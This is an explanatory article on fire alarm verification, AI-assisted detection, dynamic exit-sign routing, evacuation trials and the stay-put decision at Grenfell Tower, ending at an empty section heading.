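Alarm verification, in which a detector resets and checks again within a minute, suits brief disturbances such as a puff of steam but does little about a pan that keeps smoking. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025), the 2025 edition of NFPA 72 allows installers to enable verification only where nuisance alarms have already occurred or where the surroundings make them likely. A password or other access control must protect the setting, and the installer must note the use of verification in the system's completion record. Installers can therefore no longer enable it everywhere as a precaution, which would delay the alarm in rooms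 where nuisance alarms are not a problem.

Camera software applies the same idea over a few seconds. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a test on 49 short clips, 24 with fire or smoke and 25 without. Requiring the evidence to persist cut the number of harmless clips that triggered an alarm from 13 to one, and the system still detected 23 of the 24 fires. This is a large improvement for a short delay, but with only 25 harmless clips, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

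The same study shows that careless filtering can remove real fires. On the D-Fire images, where the software could not check for persistence, filters for colour, size and confidence cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but also cut the detection rate from 89.7% to 53.6%. The colour filter accounted for 54% of the fire images they rejected. The designers intended the filters to work with the later check on video, so these figures do not describe the complete system.

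With two-detector confirmation, the full response starts only when a second detector also operates. In the earlier example, suppose each detector responds to 99% of fires and 1% of harmless events, independently of the other. Together they confirm 98 of the 100 fires but only about 10 of the 99,900 harmless events, so 91% of the confirmed alarms are real.

Real detectors are seldom that independent. An insect inside one detector will not affect its neighbour, but steam from a shower room can reach both. If the second detector responded to half of the harmless events that set off the first, the pair would give about 500 false alarms, and only 16% of their alarms would be real. Two different kinds of sensor should help more than two of the same kind. Confirmation also takes time, because smoke has to reach the more distant detector. In a large room with widely spaced detectors, the delay could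 matter.

The positive alarm sequence suits a cause that lasts but is harmless, such as burnt toast, because a person can go and look. It allows 15 seconds to acknowledge an alarm and 180 to investigate, according to Electrical Contractor, so a single detector's alarm can wait up to 195 seconds. The sequence also needs a detailed response plan, according to NFPA Journal. The plan has to allow for travel time, because a guard who takes two minutes to reach the 20th floor has only one minute left to find the source and tell someone at the panel to reset the system. In a building like that, a camera view of the room could save more time than a faster detector, if the picture is clear and the guard knows where to look.

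### Letting a model add alarms but not cancel them

Designers can allow a learned model to raise an alarm before the smoke detector operates, but not to cancel or delay the detector's own alarm. In the cause-and-effect matrix, the model gets its own row, and the smoke detector's row stays unchanged. The alarm then sounds as soon as either one signals, so it never sounds later than it would have without the model. If the camera or the model fails, the building still has the detection it had before.

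The rule has been studied without AI. Cleary, in *Performance of Dual Photoelectric/Ionization Smoke Alarms in Full-scale Fire Tests*, analysed tests of home smoke alarms and estimated what would happen if either of two sensor types could trigger an alarm. In one series of tests, the dual alarms sounded on average 79 seconds earlier than photoelectric alarms and 539 seconds earlier than ionisation alarms. The gain was large because the two types respond differently to flaming and smouldering fires. A camera that duplicated what the smoke detector already measured would gain much less. In the office example, where the smoke detector operates 60 seconds after ignition, even a perfect model could raise the alarm at most 60 seconds earlier.

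However, false alarms add up as well. Suppose that in the same 100,000 events, the smoke detector misses 5% of fires and responds to 2% of harmless events, while the model misses 10% of fires and responds to 1% of harmless events. These rates are illustrative, and the table assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent.

| Design | Fires missed, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector alone | 5 | 1,998 |
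| Model may only add alarms | 0.5 | 2,977 |
| Model may only cancel alarms | 14.5 | 20 |

The add-only design catches 4.5 more fires and gives 979 more false alarms, or about 218 for each extra fire. It may also give earlier warning of fires that the smoke detector would have caught anyway, a benefit the table does not include. Errors shared by the model and the smoke detector would reduce both the extra fires caught and the extra false alarms. If steam often set off both devices, fewer of the model's false alarms would be new. If the model missed the same fires as the smoke detector, it would catch no extra fires, though it might still catch some sooner.

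Gas sensors involve the same trade-off between early detection and false alarms. They can detect toxic emissions before smoke reaches a detector, according to *Chemical Sensor Systems and Associated Algorithms for Fire Detection*, a 2018 review. But cheap ones also respond to vapours from cooking and cleaning. According to the review, pattern-recognition software is the only way to make them less prone to false alarms.

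The best argument for letting the model cancel alarms is that false alarms are the larger everyday problem. A model that can only add alarms cannot prevent any of the 178,003 false alarms that equipment caused in England, and it would probably add to them. If the extra false alarms made occupants hesitate 30 seconds longer in a real fire, the model would have to detect fires more than 30 seconds earlier on average to get them out sooner.

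In the table, though, cancelling avoids about 208 false alarms for each additional fire missed. That is worthwhile only if a missed fire does less harm than 208 false alarms. People may still notice a missed fire, and sprinklers may control it, so the harm varies from building to building. It could be small in an office during working hours. In a hotel at night, the smoke detector may be the only thing that wakes the guests, and 208 false alarms would do far less harm than one missed fire. None of the recent tests included enough real fires to show how often a model would cancel an alarm for a real fire.

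In the add-only design, a positive alarm sequence could spare occupants most of the model's false alarms, because staff could cancel them before the general alarm sounded. When only the model signals, staff would get the usual time to check. When the smoke detector signals, the general alarm would sound at once, even if staff were still investigating. If the model was 539 seconds ahead of the smoke detector and nobody reset the system, the alarm would sound after at most 195 seconds, which is still 344 seconds sooner than without the model. If the model was only 79 seconds ahead, the alarm would sound no earlier than without the model, but someone would already be on the way to the room. A reset would have to clear only the model's signal, so that a guard who wrongly dismissed it could not also silence the smoke detector.

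This arrangement depends on keeping an independent smoke detector, which may become harder. *The Winds of Code Change* (Hammerberg, 2025) reports that recent changes to NFPA 72 reflect an expectation that multi-sensor detectors will replace simple photoelectric and ionisation ones, because they resist unwanted alarms better. A multi-sensor detector may already hold back an alarm when there is smoke but no other sign of fire. It can still serve as the conventional detector if its internal rule is fixed and a laboratory has tested it against standard fires. But if a manufacturer replaced that rule with a learned model, the model could cancel alarms even though the building's matrix appeared to forbid it.

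The 2025 edition of NFPA 72 also covers thermal image detectors, which use infrared cameras to find overheated material. They can respond before a fire produces anything visible, so they are good candidates for add-only use. The code has no standard spacing table for these detectors. A designer must instead show that each installation will meet its goals, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72*.

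A model can also cancel an alarm indirectly, by influencing the person at the panel. Suppose a smoke detector operates and the screen beside the panel shows a camera model's fire probability of 2%. The guard may take the low number as proof that the alarm is false and reset the system without going to look, although the fire may be behind a partition, out of the camera's view. To preserve the add-only rule, the display could show the live picture and the model's positive findings but leave out low scores. The guard would then still have to check the room before dismissing the alarm.

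## Directing people to a safe exit

An ordinary exit sign points the same way even when there is smoke behind the door. A dynamic exit sign can change direction or mark a route as unsafe. The software that controls it has to keep updating the route as the fire grows and allow for where the smoke will be by the time people get there.

### Finding the shortest route

Routing software commonly uses the approach described in *A WSN-Based Tool for Urban and Industrial Fire-Fighting*, which treats the building as a graph. Each room is a point, and each connection between rooms is a link. The outdoors is a single point that any number of exits can link to. The software uses current fire measurements to give each link a weight, with higher weights for more dangerous links. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight from every room to the outdoors.

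Suppose an office has a north and a south corridor. With no fire, the software compares routes by walking time alone. The north corridor is 25 seconds from the office and 15 from the outdoors, and the south corridor is 40 seconds from the office and 20 from the outdoors. Dijkstra's algorithm starts outdoors and works inwards, reaching the north corridor at 15 seconds and the south corridor at 20. It then extends the shorter route to the office, for a total of 15 + 25 = 40 seconds. Going through the south corridor would take 60 seconds, so the office sign points north. If smoke closes the north corridor, the software removes the links through it and searches again, and the sign turns south. One search covers every room, so signs in different rooms cannot send people in circles.

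A related algorithm, A*, saves computing time by estimating how far each point is from the exit. *Algorithmic Evaluation of Fire Evacuation Efficiency Under Dynamic Crowd and Smoke Conditions* compares the two in simulations of eight fires in a six-level underground station. When the weight assigned to each part of a route stayed fixed, both algorithms gave the same maximum evacuation time. When crowding and smoke changed the weights during the evacuation, the times differed, but in no regular pattern. Both algorithms depend on these weights, and a weight based only on current readings can be out of date before anyone reaches the exit.

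### From distance to dose

A better cost is the harm that a person would suffer on the way. Fire engineers measure the harm from toxic gases by the fractional effective dose (FED), the dose a person has accumulated as a fraction of the dose expected to incapacitate them. In its simplest form,

FED = ∫ [C₁(t)/D₁ + C₂(t)/D₂ + …] dt,

where C is the concentration of each gas where the person is at time t, and D is the concentration multiplied by time that would incapacitate them. For carbon monoxide, engineers commonly set D at 35,000 parts per million times minutes, so ten minutes at 3,500 parts per million gives an FED of 1. Designers often use a limit of about 0.3, because some people collapse at much lower doses than others.

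Now suppose a fire starts near the north corridor. The dose rates in this example are illustrative and severe.

| | Near route | Far route |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get out | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Dose rate now | 0.002 per second | 0.003 per second |
| Dose rate after 20 seconds | 0.02 per second | 0.003 per second |
| FED, using current rates | 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 | 60 × 0.003 = 0.18 |
| FED, using the forecast | 20 × 0.002 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.44 | 60 × 0.003 = 0.18 |

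Software that uses only the current rates picks the near route, but with a correct forecast it would pick the far one. The forecast has to be fairly accurate, because if the smoke thickened after 35 seconds instead of 20, the near route would give a dose of only 0.17 and would be slightly better. The dose also depends on how soon people start moving. Someone who takes 30 seconds to start, as in the earlier office example, would meet thick smoke along the whole near route and take in a dose of 0.80.

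If the chance that the smoke will thicken is q, the expected dose on the near route is 0.08 + 0.36q. This exceeds the far route's dose of 0.18 when q is more than about 28%, so a risk above that level justifies the longer walk, provided that the far route stays as clear as predicted.

### Safe Step

In June 2026, NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires* announced Safe Step, a machine-learning model that chooses the route with the lowest fractional effective dose (FED). Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

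Such a model has three basic elements. In evacuation, the state describes the situation, such as the person's position and the fire conditions; an action is a move to a neighbouring position; and the reward is a score for each move. Fang and colleagues base their reward on FED to favour safer and more efficient paths. The simplest such reward would be minus the dose the person takes in during the move, so the route with the lowest FED would have the highest total reward.

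Q-learning estimates the total future reward, Q, for each action in each state. With that simple reward, the rule is

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. In the office example, a trained model would give the first move towards the near exit a Q of −0.44 and the first move towards the far exit −0.18. It would choose the far exit because −0.18 is higher. A large building has too many combinations of position and fire conditions to list, so Safe Step uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q for each of them.

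*Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (2019) had already applied this method to evacuation. Its model first learned the shortest paths through the building and then trained on spreading fire, bottlenecks and uncertainty. Safe Step's main addition is a reward based on how the smoke affects the person.

NIST trains the Safe Step model on a building's layout and on data from NIST's own fire simulation software. In a real fire, the model would update its recommendations from live sensor readings, without running a new simulation, and dynamic exit signs could then display them.

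Fang and colleagues compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm in two test cases. Safe Step's route reduced FED by about 62% in the first, and in the second it found a usable route where the Dijkstra-based model failed. On a more complex floor, Safe Step consistently found routes with lower FED from arbitrary starting positions.

These results show the value of looking ahead, but not that a router needs reinforcement learning to do it. Dijkstra's algorithm received only current conditions. With a forecast of dose rates, an ordinary graph search that kept track of arrival times would also choose the far route in the office example. *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to get such a forecast, using a neural network that predicts which areas will become unsafe from a series of temperature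 readings. A separate route planner can then avoid those areas. A fairer test of Safe Step would give it and the graph search the same forecast.

The 62% is also a relative reduction. Cutting a dose from 0.8 to 0.3 could save a life, while cutting it from 0.05 to 0.02 would make little difference. Safe Step learned from simulated fires, so its advice could be poor in a fire that develops differently, for instance because someone has wedged open a fire door.

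NIST describes its evacuation model, Safe Step, as early research, although *NIST Releases AI Model for Fire Evacuation* (2026), published by ANSI, which coordinates American standards, calls predictive evacuation "now a reality". Safe Step handles only one storey so far, and NIST's researchers estimate that technologies like it could start to appear in five to ten years. Widespread use would depend on regulatory approval, reliability tests and integration with existing safety systems.

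### Sharing out the exits

Safe Step does not yet model how evacuees get in each other's way. If every sign directs people to the far exit and a queue adds a minute there, the dose on that route rises from 0.18 to 0.36, which is below the near route's 0.44 but above the 0.3 limit. NIST plans a version with several interacting agents, each representing an occupant, which could divide people between exits and coordinate access points for fire crews.

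*A Hybrid Sensor-Fusion and Graph-Based Routing Model* (2026) addresses crowding without a learned model. Its software combines temperature, smoke, carbon dioxide and crowd-density readings into a risk score, using weights set by engineers. The score has hysteresis, so a route must improve by a clear margin before it counts as safe again. For example, a route might become unsafe at a score of 0.6 and safe again only below 0.4. Without this gap, a score hovering around 0.6 could make a sign flip back and forth.

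To prevent queues, the software adds a "virtual load" to a route for each person it sends there. Suppose both routes in the office are free of smoke and each person adds one second to a route's estimated time. The software sends the first 20 people to the near exit, which raises that route's time from 40 seconds to 60, the same as the far exit's. It then alternates between the two, so out of 100 people, it sends 60 to the near exit and 40 to the far one.

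In simulations of 13 scenarios in four real buildings, this coordination made the maximum evacuation time more consistent, with a standard deviation 2.7 to 4.9 times smaller than with an uncoordinated algorithm. The mean time was usually within 1% of the uncoordinated algorithm's, and about 9% longer at worst. Coordination therefore made very slow evacuations less likely but did not make the average one faster. The software avoided fire and smoke except when the fire spread faster than the system updated its sensor classifications. A learned model that used the same readings would face the same delay unless it predicted the spread.

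The main attraction of this approach is that an engineer, or an investigator after a fire, can trace why a sign pointed left, from the sensor reading through the risk score to the weight given to each route. With Safe Step, an investigator could rerun the neural network on the recorded data and get its Q values, but these would not show which assumption about the fire was wrong.

*A Hybrid Sensor-Fusion and Graph-Based Routing Model* concludes that fixed rules can adapt about as well as learned ones. But its coordination results were measured against an uncoordinated algorithm, so they do not show whether Safe Step would give people a lower dose. The fixed rules also respond to measured danger, while Safe Step uses a forecast. In the office example, fixed rules without a forecast could still send people north.

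A designer can also combine the two approaches. *BiLSTM guided LPA planning, re-planning, and backtracking* uses a learned model to estimate how good the rest of each route is and to predict which routes will force people to turn back. A conventional search algorithm then uses these estimates within limits that preserve its guarantee of finding the best path. In simulations of a multi-floor academic building, this cut the average evacuation time by up to 9.6% compared with the same planner without the learned model. Designers can inspect the final choice of route, but the estimates behind it are harder to explain.

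### Whether people follow the signs

A sign can direct people to a safe exit only if they notice it. Galea, Xie and Lawrence, in *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, sent volunteers one at a time through an unfamiliar university building after a fire alarm. At a junction with two similar corridors, 77% of the 53 people whose data they analysed noticed a sign with a flashing green arrow, and all of those followed it. In an earlier experiment at the same place, 38% noticed an ordinary sign. The 12 people who missed the flashing sign split evenly between the two corridors.

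This was part of the work behind GETAWAY, a European project that went on to test dynamic exit signs in a railway station near Barcelona. The researchers also needed a symbol for a closed exit, so Galea, Xie and colleagues surveyed 613 people about four designs in *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*. They chose the usual exit sign with a red cross over it. More than 90% of respondents understood the idea, though just over half of them worked in fire safety.

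The station trials used a 38-metre platform with four exits. Volunteers who knew little about the station stood as if waiting for a train until a voice alarm sounded. In the baseline trial, which had ordinary signs and a message to use the nearest exit, 99% of the 139 participants used their nearest exit. In the later trials, the signs directed everyone to Exit D at one end of the platform and marked the other three exits as closed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*, by Galea, Xie and colleagues, gives the results for the people who started closer to another exit.

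| Trial | Signs at the closed exits | Voice message | Participants | Share redirected to Exit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Red cross only | Use your nearest exit | 152 | 43% |
| 2014, first | Red cross and arrow to Exit D | Use your nearest exit | 171 | 49% |
| 2014, second | Red cross and arrow to Exit D | Leave immediately | 139 | 58% |
| 2014, third | Red cross and arrow to Exit D | Leave immediately | 64, all at the far end | 66% |

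In the 2013 trial, some people used a closed exit even though they knew it was closed, because they could not see the only green arrow, at the far end of the platform, and did not know where else to go. Galea and colleagues concluded that a sign marking an exit as closed must also point to an open one. This change raised the share of people redirected by six percentage points, and removing the contradictory words "nearest exit" added nine more. Each of the first two trials in 2014 had only about 110 people who started closer to another exit, so the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The combined 15-point rise is stronger evidence that the two changes together helped.

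The third trial in 2014 was the hardest, because the signs directed everyone past three apparently usable exits. Of the 64 participants, 42 passed all three, and the other 22 left by the first, even though the scenario placed the fire in the lobby behind it. There was no smoke to warn them, and in a real fire some might have turned back. But anyone relying on redirection should expect a substantial minority to ignore the signs.

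Extra information can also confuse people. In the questionnaires from the last two trials, 22% of respondents said that combining a cross and an arrow confused them. While 83% found a sign with one cross and one arrow helpful, only 70% found a sign with two crosses and an arrow helpful. A router that closes several exits at once may therefore need to show only the open one.

In virtual reality, researchers can add a visible fire. In *Fire evacuation supported by centralized and decentralized visual guidance systems*, Zhao, Schwabe and colleagues had 94 people try to escape from a virtual three-storey museum on a desktop screen. Participants had five minutes to get out, and they succeeded in 88% of trials with adaptive signs and 67% of trials with signs that always pointed along the shortest route.

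The experiment favoured the adaptive signs in two ways. The researchers placed fires where they blocked normally safe routes, and they set the adaptive signs by hand, so the signs were never wrong. The 21-point gap is best read as the benefit of correct directions over directions that ignore the fire. Adaptive signs that rely on bad data could lose that benefit. The virtual smoke did not spread, and participants' health scores fell at a steady rate wherever they were, apart from an extra loss close to the flames, so the study could not test the choice between a short smoky route and a long clear one.

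### When no route is clear

Wong, Wang and colleagues, in *Safe evacuation framework with intelligent dynamic exit sign system*, a 2025 paper from Hong Kong, deal with a harder case, in which every route from a sign appears dangerous. Their system uses six rules:

1. Sensors must detect at least smoke, and preferably temperature as well.
2. At least one sensor must be between each pair of neighbouring signs.
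3. Each exit door must have a sensor nearby, and the system treats the exit as closed when that sensor triggers.
4. A sign must show a warning in any direction that does not lead to a safe exit.
5. A sign returns to its ordinary static display if every direction would show a warning.
6. A sign also returns to its static display if it is within the area covered by a triggered sensor.

These rules are fixed logic. Four on-off sensors have only 16 combinations, so a reviewer could check every one. Twenty sensors would have about a million, too many to check by hand but easy for a computer.

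Wong and colleagues tested the system without people in a 1:50 model of a road tunnel, 1.7 metres long. The model had three signs and four temperature sensors, which triggered at 58°C. Four tests used a candle fire scaled to represent a burning car, and the fifth used a larger one to represent a bus. The first sensor triggered three to nine seconds after the start, and the signs changed less than a tenth of a second later. The signs showed the intended pattern in all five tests.

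The tests show that the rules and electronics work together, but a real tunnel would respond more slowly. Under the usual scaling rules, events in a 1:50 model happen about seven times faster than at full size, so the model's response time of three to nine seconds would become roughly 20 to 65 seconds. In a real fire, smoke detectors might trigger earlier than heat sensors because smoke can spread faster than hot air.

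The bus test also shows a drawback that returning to static signs can have. For the first 22 seconds after the sensor triggered, the sign nearest the fire pointed away from the bus and towards an exit. Then hot air under the ceiling triggered a sensor on the exit side too. With warnings in both directions, the sign returned to its static display, which shows a preset route even if that route leads past the burning bus. The fire was still on one side and the other two signs still pointed to the exit, so the best route had probably not changed, but the sign no longer showed it.

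Wong and colleagues accept that guiding people through smoke might improve their chances of survival, but consider it ethically problematic because "instructing people to move through hazardous conditions can be seen as irresponsible". They argue that returning to ordinary signs, which the public already accepts, avoids the dilemma. They also want to reduce errors, since smoke behaves differently in every fire.

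The claim about responsibility is weak, because an ordinary exit sign is also an instruction. If its preset route leads through smoke, people who follow it walk through smoke, and the designers chose that outcome when they wrote the rule. Occupants also cannot tell that the system has stopped giving advice, so they may reasonably assume that a lit exit sign is correct. If two routes are dangerous but one is clearly less so, public familiarity with the sign is a poor reason not to tell people which one it is.

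The concern about errors is more persuasive. Suppose people would receive a dose of 0.3 on one route and 0.9 on the other. A system that picked the better route 80% of the time would result in an average dose of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. A static sign that was right half the time would result in 0.60. But if sensors that report only "smoke" or "no smoke" had triggered on both routes, the system might do no better than the static sign. It should therefore return to static signs when its advice is no more reliable than theirs, rather than whenever every route has smoke. Designers could measure that reliability in fire simulations and full-scale tests.

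People who heard that signs had sent others into smoke might lose trust in the signs and ignore them in the next fire, even when a clear route was available. That could justify some caution, but Wong and colleagues' experiment had no participants, so it provides no evidence about trust.

The alternatives to a static sign also have problems. Showing red crosses in every direction would repeat a problem from the 2013 GETAWAY trial, in which people who saw no open exit used a closed one. Wong and colleagues suggest adding spoken announcements, which could explain that the smoke is thinner on one side or tell people to stay where they are. Telling people to stay raises the question of when they should evacuate.

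### Correcting a wrong sign

A correction can come too late to help. Suppose the sign in the office example wrongly points to the near route and changes after people have set off. They must walk back to the office to take the far route, and after 20 seconds the whole near route is full of thick smoke.

| Time after setting off when the sign changes | FED if they continue | FED if they turn back |
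|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 15 seconds | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 20 seconds | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Turning back helps only if the sign changes within about 15 seconds. After that, even if the far route is safer from the office, people already further along the near route would receive a higher dose by turning back than by continuing. Routing software should therefore account for the walk back, and signs along the near route may need to keep pointing forwards after the sign in the office has changed.

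Software can meet this deadline if the sensors detect the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the system recalculated the routes less than two seconds after a fire event, whether one central computer or the individual signs did the calculations. But if smoke is in a corridor without a working sensor, the software receives no data that would make it change the sign.

Someone at the control desk might see that smoke on a camera. In the GETAWAY design, software compares the detector readings with a library of simulated fires, counts people through security cameras and ranks the evacuation plans prepared for the building. A human controller makes the final choice. This could work for the first directions if the controller chose a plan while staff were still investigating the alarm, but it is much less suitable for a later correction. The American positive alarm sequence gives staff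 15 seconds to acknowledge a signal, which would use up all the time available in the example. Zhao and colleagues also think a manager could not operate the signs by hand in a fire. Wong and colleagues report that China has required directional exit signs on the floors of complex buildings since 2008, but that people control them manually.

The software should therefore be able to change signs without waiting for consent. The person at the desk should be able to override it by closing an exit or corridor with one command, after which the software recalculates every sign. If they had to change each arrow separately, they might leave two signs pointing at each other. They also need to change the voice message, because an announcement to use the nearest exit would contradict the new signs.

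The incident commander usually arrives too late to help on the floor where the fire started, but may still have time to correct signs on other floors, for example to keep people out of a staircase that crews are using. Occupants can respond fastest, since someone who opens a door and sees smoke can turn round at once. But some people follow even faulty guidance, and may keep going if a sign points them onward. A fire warden on the floor can stand at the door and send people the other way.

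## Choosing between staying put and evacuating

Exit signs help only people who should leave, and in many blocks of flats the plan is for most residents to stay at home while firefighters put the fire out. Someone has to notice if that plan stops working and decide whether to evacuate everyone by the stairs.

### Three strategies

| Strategy | Who leaves first | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Full evacuation | Everyone | The stairs have room for everyone and stay clear until the last person is out |
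| Phased evacuation | The fire floor and its neighbours | The floors hold back the fire until the other storeys have left |
| Stay put | People in the burning flat, and anyone whom heat or smoke reaches | The flat's walls, floors and doors contain the fire until crews put it out |

Fire engineers call this containment "compartmentation". Under the Scottish Government's building guidance in *Fire and rescue service facilities*, fire separation should leave residents of all other flats "safe to remain" at home. The guidance still allows for crews to evacuate a few more flats and, "on very rare occasions", the whole building.

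The assumption behind staying put usually holds. Dany Cotton, then London's fire commissioner, said that the city had seen more than 5,000 high-rise fires in five years and that staying put was right in virtually all of them, according to the Irish broadcaster Newstalk. The figure shows that staying put rarely goes wrong, but it doesn't show that staying is always better than leaving, because many of those fires were probably small enough that evacuating would have been safe too.

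Switching from staying put to evacuating during a fire is a bigger step than changing an escape route. If a sign points the wrong way, software can reverse it, and the error affects only the people following it. An order to evacuate a tower sends hundreds of people into shared stairs that firefighters may also be climbing. Many of those people come straight from bed, and some cannot walk down unaided. A commander cannot simply reverse the order five minutes later, because people would have to climb against the flow, and smoke may have entered flats whose doors they left open.

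Keeping residents in place can be as irreversible as evacuating them, because they lose the chance to leave if smoke fills the stairs. The commander therefore has a deadline for ordering an evacuation but does not know when it is.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 25-storey London block with one staircase. On 14 June 2017, a faulty fridge-freezer started a fire on the fourth floor that spread to combustible cladding on the outside walls. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) reconstructed the events of that night.

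| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:54 | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
| 00:59 | The first firefighters arrive |
| 01:09 | The fire breaks out into the cladding |
| 01:20 | Many lobbies have started to fill with smoke |
| 01:27 | The fire reaches the roof |
| 01:30 | A caller on floor 22 reports fire entering a flat; 112 of the 297 people inside have left |
| 01:50 | 168 people have left, and the stairs are starting to fill with smoke |
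| 02:20 | Smoke in the stairs poses a risk to life |
| 02:35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
| 02:47 | The incident commander withdraws the stay-put advice |

The fire killed 71 people. Most counts give 72, because they include a resident who escaped and died seven months later.

The inquiry found that commanders should have decided to evacuate between 01:30 and 01:50. Inside Housing's *'Stay put' advice failed* reports that Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who advised the inquiry, judged that stay put had failed at 01:26. Of the 129 people still inside at 01:50, 59 escaped.

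The pace of escape gives a rough check on the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's timings. In the 15 minutes from 01:15, 77 people came down the stairs, although the official advice was to stay. At that rate, the 185 people inside at 01:30 would have needed until about 02:06 to get out, and the 129 inside at 01:50 until about 02:15, five minutes before the smoke became a risk to life. People could have come down the stairs faster, but crews would also have needed time to alert everyone and help those who could not walk. The inquiry accepted that a mass evacuation would have put residents and firefighters at serious risk, but concluded that a prompt one would probably have saved many more lives. When Assistant Commissioner Andrew Roe took command at 02:44, it was too late for a managed evacuation of the whole tower.

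The first incident commander, Michael Dowden, stood outside and could see the flames climbing, but he did not know what residents were telling the control room. By 01:50 the control room had taken 37 calls from the tower about 23 flats, and in about 20 of those calls people were trapped or needed continuous guidance. A fatal fire at Lakanal House, another London block, had produced four such calls in 2009. Dowden would have known from the number of calls how many people were in danger, and from its rapid growth that firefighting was not working. He would also have known from the callers' locations, scattered from floor 3 to floor 23, that he could not count on any part of the tower staying safe.

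He also lacked reports from the crews inside about the lobbies and stairs. The video link from the police helicopter failed, and the brigade's database listed the building as having 20 floors and contained no plans. Call handlers had no organised way to pool what callers told them. Early on, the handlers told residents that the fire was confined to floor 4 when it had already reached the top.

But better information might not have been enough. Although Dowden had asked for 25 fire engines by 01:31 and later said he had "felt helpless", he did not consider evacuating the tower. The more senior officers who began arriving a minute later did not suggest it either. The inquiry blamed a lack of training more than the individuals. Nobody had taught them how to recognise that a tower needed evacuating, and stay put had become "an article of faith" in the brigade.

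Dowden also had no reliable way to give the order to evacuate. *Dr Barbara Lane report* explains that the tower had no building-wide alarm, manual or automatic, and that this complied with the official guidance. Crews would have had to knock on doors and use loudhailers while call handlers told callers to leave.

### An alarm that only fire crews can sound

The inquiry recommended that every high-rise residential building, old or new, be equipped for fire crews to send an evacuation signal to all or part of it. It also called for evacuation plans, training for fire services and a direct link between the control room and the incident commander.

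An evacuation alert system has a control panel from which firefighters operate sounders inside each flat, according to BSI, the British standards body. It is separate from the automatic fire alarm, so a detector cannot set it off. The current British standard for these systems, BS 8629:2019+A1:2023, gives crews a way to depart from a stay put strategy in extremely rare cases. BSI's *What is BS 8629:2019+A1:2023* points out that the standard does not imply that stay put is the wrong strategy.

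In England, Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the legal fire requirements in the Building Regulations, now provides for alert systems in new blocks of flats over 18 metres. The government has not required owners to add them to existing blocks. According to the Home Office's *Progress against the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 1 recommendations, February 2025* (2025), there was too little evidence that the systems work.

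The evidence on evacuating high-rise residential buildings is thin. A review for the UK government, *Evacuation from fire in high-rise residential buildings*, found a general lack of robust research. The University of Central Lancashire then ran live tests of five strategies, which the Home Office's *Strategies for evacuation of occupants from high-rise residential buildings involved in fire* (2024) summarises. The Fire Brigades Union's *Letter to Home Secretary* (2024) describes the test site as a disused 17-storey tower. One test, of an alert system with a single staircase, involved 80 evacuees, about a quarter of the number of people in Grenfell Tower. The union also complained that the national evacuation guidelines based on this work contain no procedures for people who cannot use the stairs.

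However, weak evidence is a poor reason to leave existing blocks without a building-wide signal. Fire commanders are now better trained than Dowden was, but in blocks without an alert system they must still rely largely on loudhailers, telephones and knocking on doors.

The assumption behind stay put is also under review. In its second phase, the inquiry called effective compartmentation "a questionable assumption" because of new materials and the practice of adding cladding to old buildings. The UK government expects to publish recommendations in 2027 for updating the guidance, according to its *Progress report May 2026* (2026). Under amendments listed in the government's *Approved Document B volume 2* and in force since 30 September 2026, new blocks of 18 metres or more should have more than one common staircase. A second staircase makes a mistaken evacuation less dangerous, because crews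 can keep one staircase for firefighting and send residents down the other.

### Why keep the decision manual?

The best reason not to let warnings set off the sounders automatically is that containment rarely fails across a whole building. Suppose it does so in one of every 5,000 high-rise fires, and a detection system always recognises it but also gives a false warning in 1% of the other fires. The system would then give about 50 false warnings for every true one. If each warning set off the sounders, residents would evacuate about 50 towers needlessly for every necessary evacuation, sometimes through smoky lobbies they would otherwise have avoided.

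The commander needs to know whether residents can get out safely as well as whether the fire has spread. By 02:20 at Grenfell, a system could have correctly reported that containment had failed, but an automatic order to leave would have sent people into dangerous smoke, though staying was dangerous too. The choice depended on the conditions on each landing, which residents needed carrying and where crews could meet them. Software would have this information only if people or sensors supplied it, and firefighters would still have to help carry out any order to leave.

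### What a machine might notice first

The opposing argument is that a machine would not delay evacuation out of faith in stay put. Networked smoke detectors in Grenfell's lobbies could have shown smoke on many floors by about 01:20. That was ten minutes before the earliest time the inquiry thought the decision to evacuate should have been made, and 75 minutes before the control room changed its advice.

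This would not have required AI. A fixed rule could warn the commander when detectors on, say, four floors other than the burning flat's go off within ten minutes. A learned model might be better at telling a real failure from smoke that leaked through one open door, or at forecasting how long the stairs would stay clear. But so few buildings have failed in this way that developers would have to train it mostly on simulated fires. Indoor detectors may also not pick up flames on an outside wall until the fire breaks back in.

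None of the experiments described so far tested a system that recommends switching from stay put to evacuation. Safe Step and GETAWAY both direct people who are already leaving. Since March 2022, London Fire Brigade has used an app that displays information from trapped callers at the incident and in the control room at the same time. It would have given Dowden the information from the calls he was missing, but it leaves the commander to draw conclusions from it. The case for automated advice therefore rests on what happened at Grenfell rather than on trials.

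### Advice, countdown or manual control

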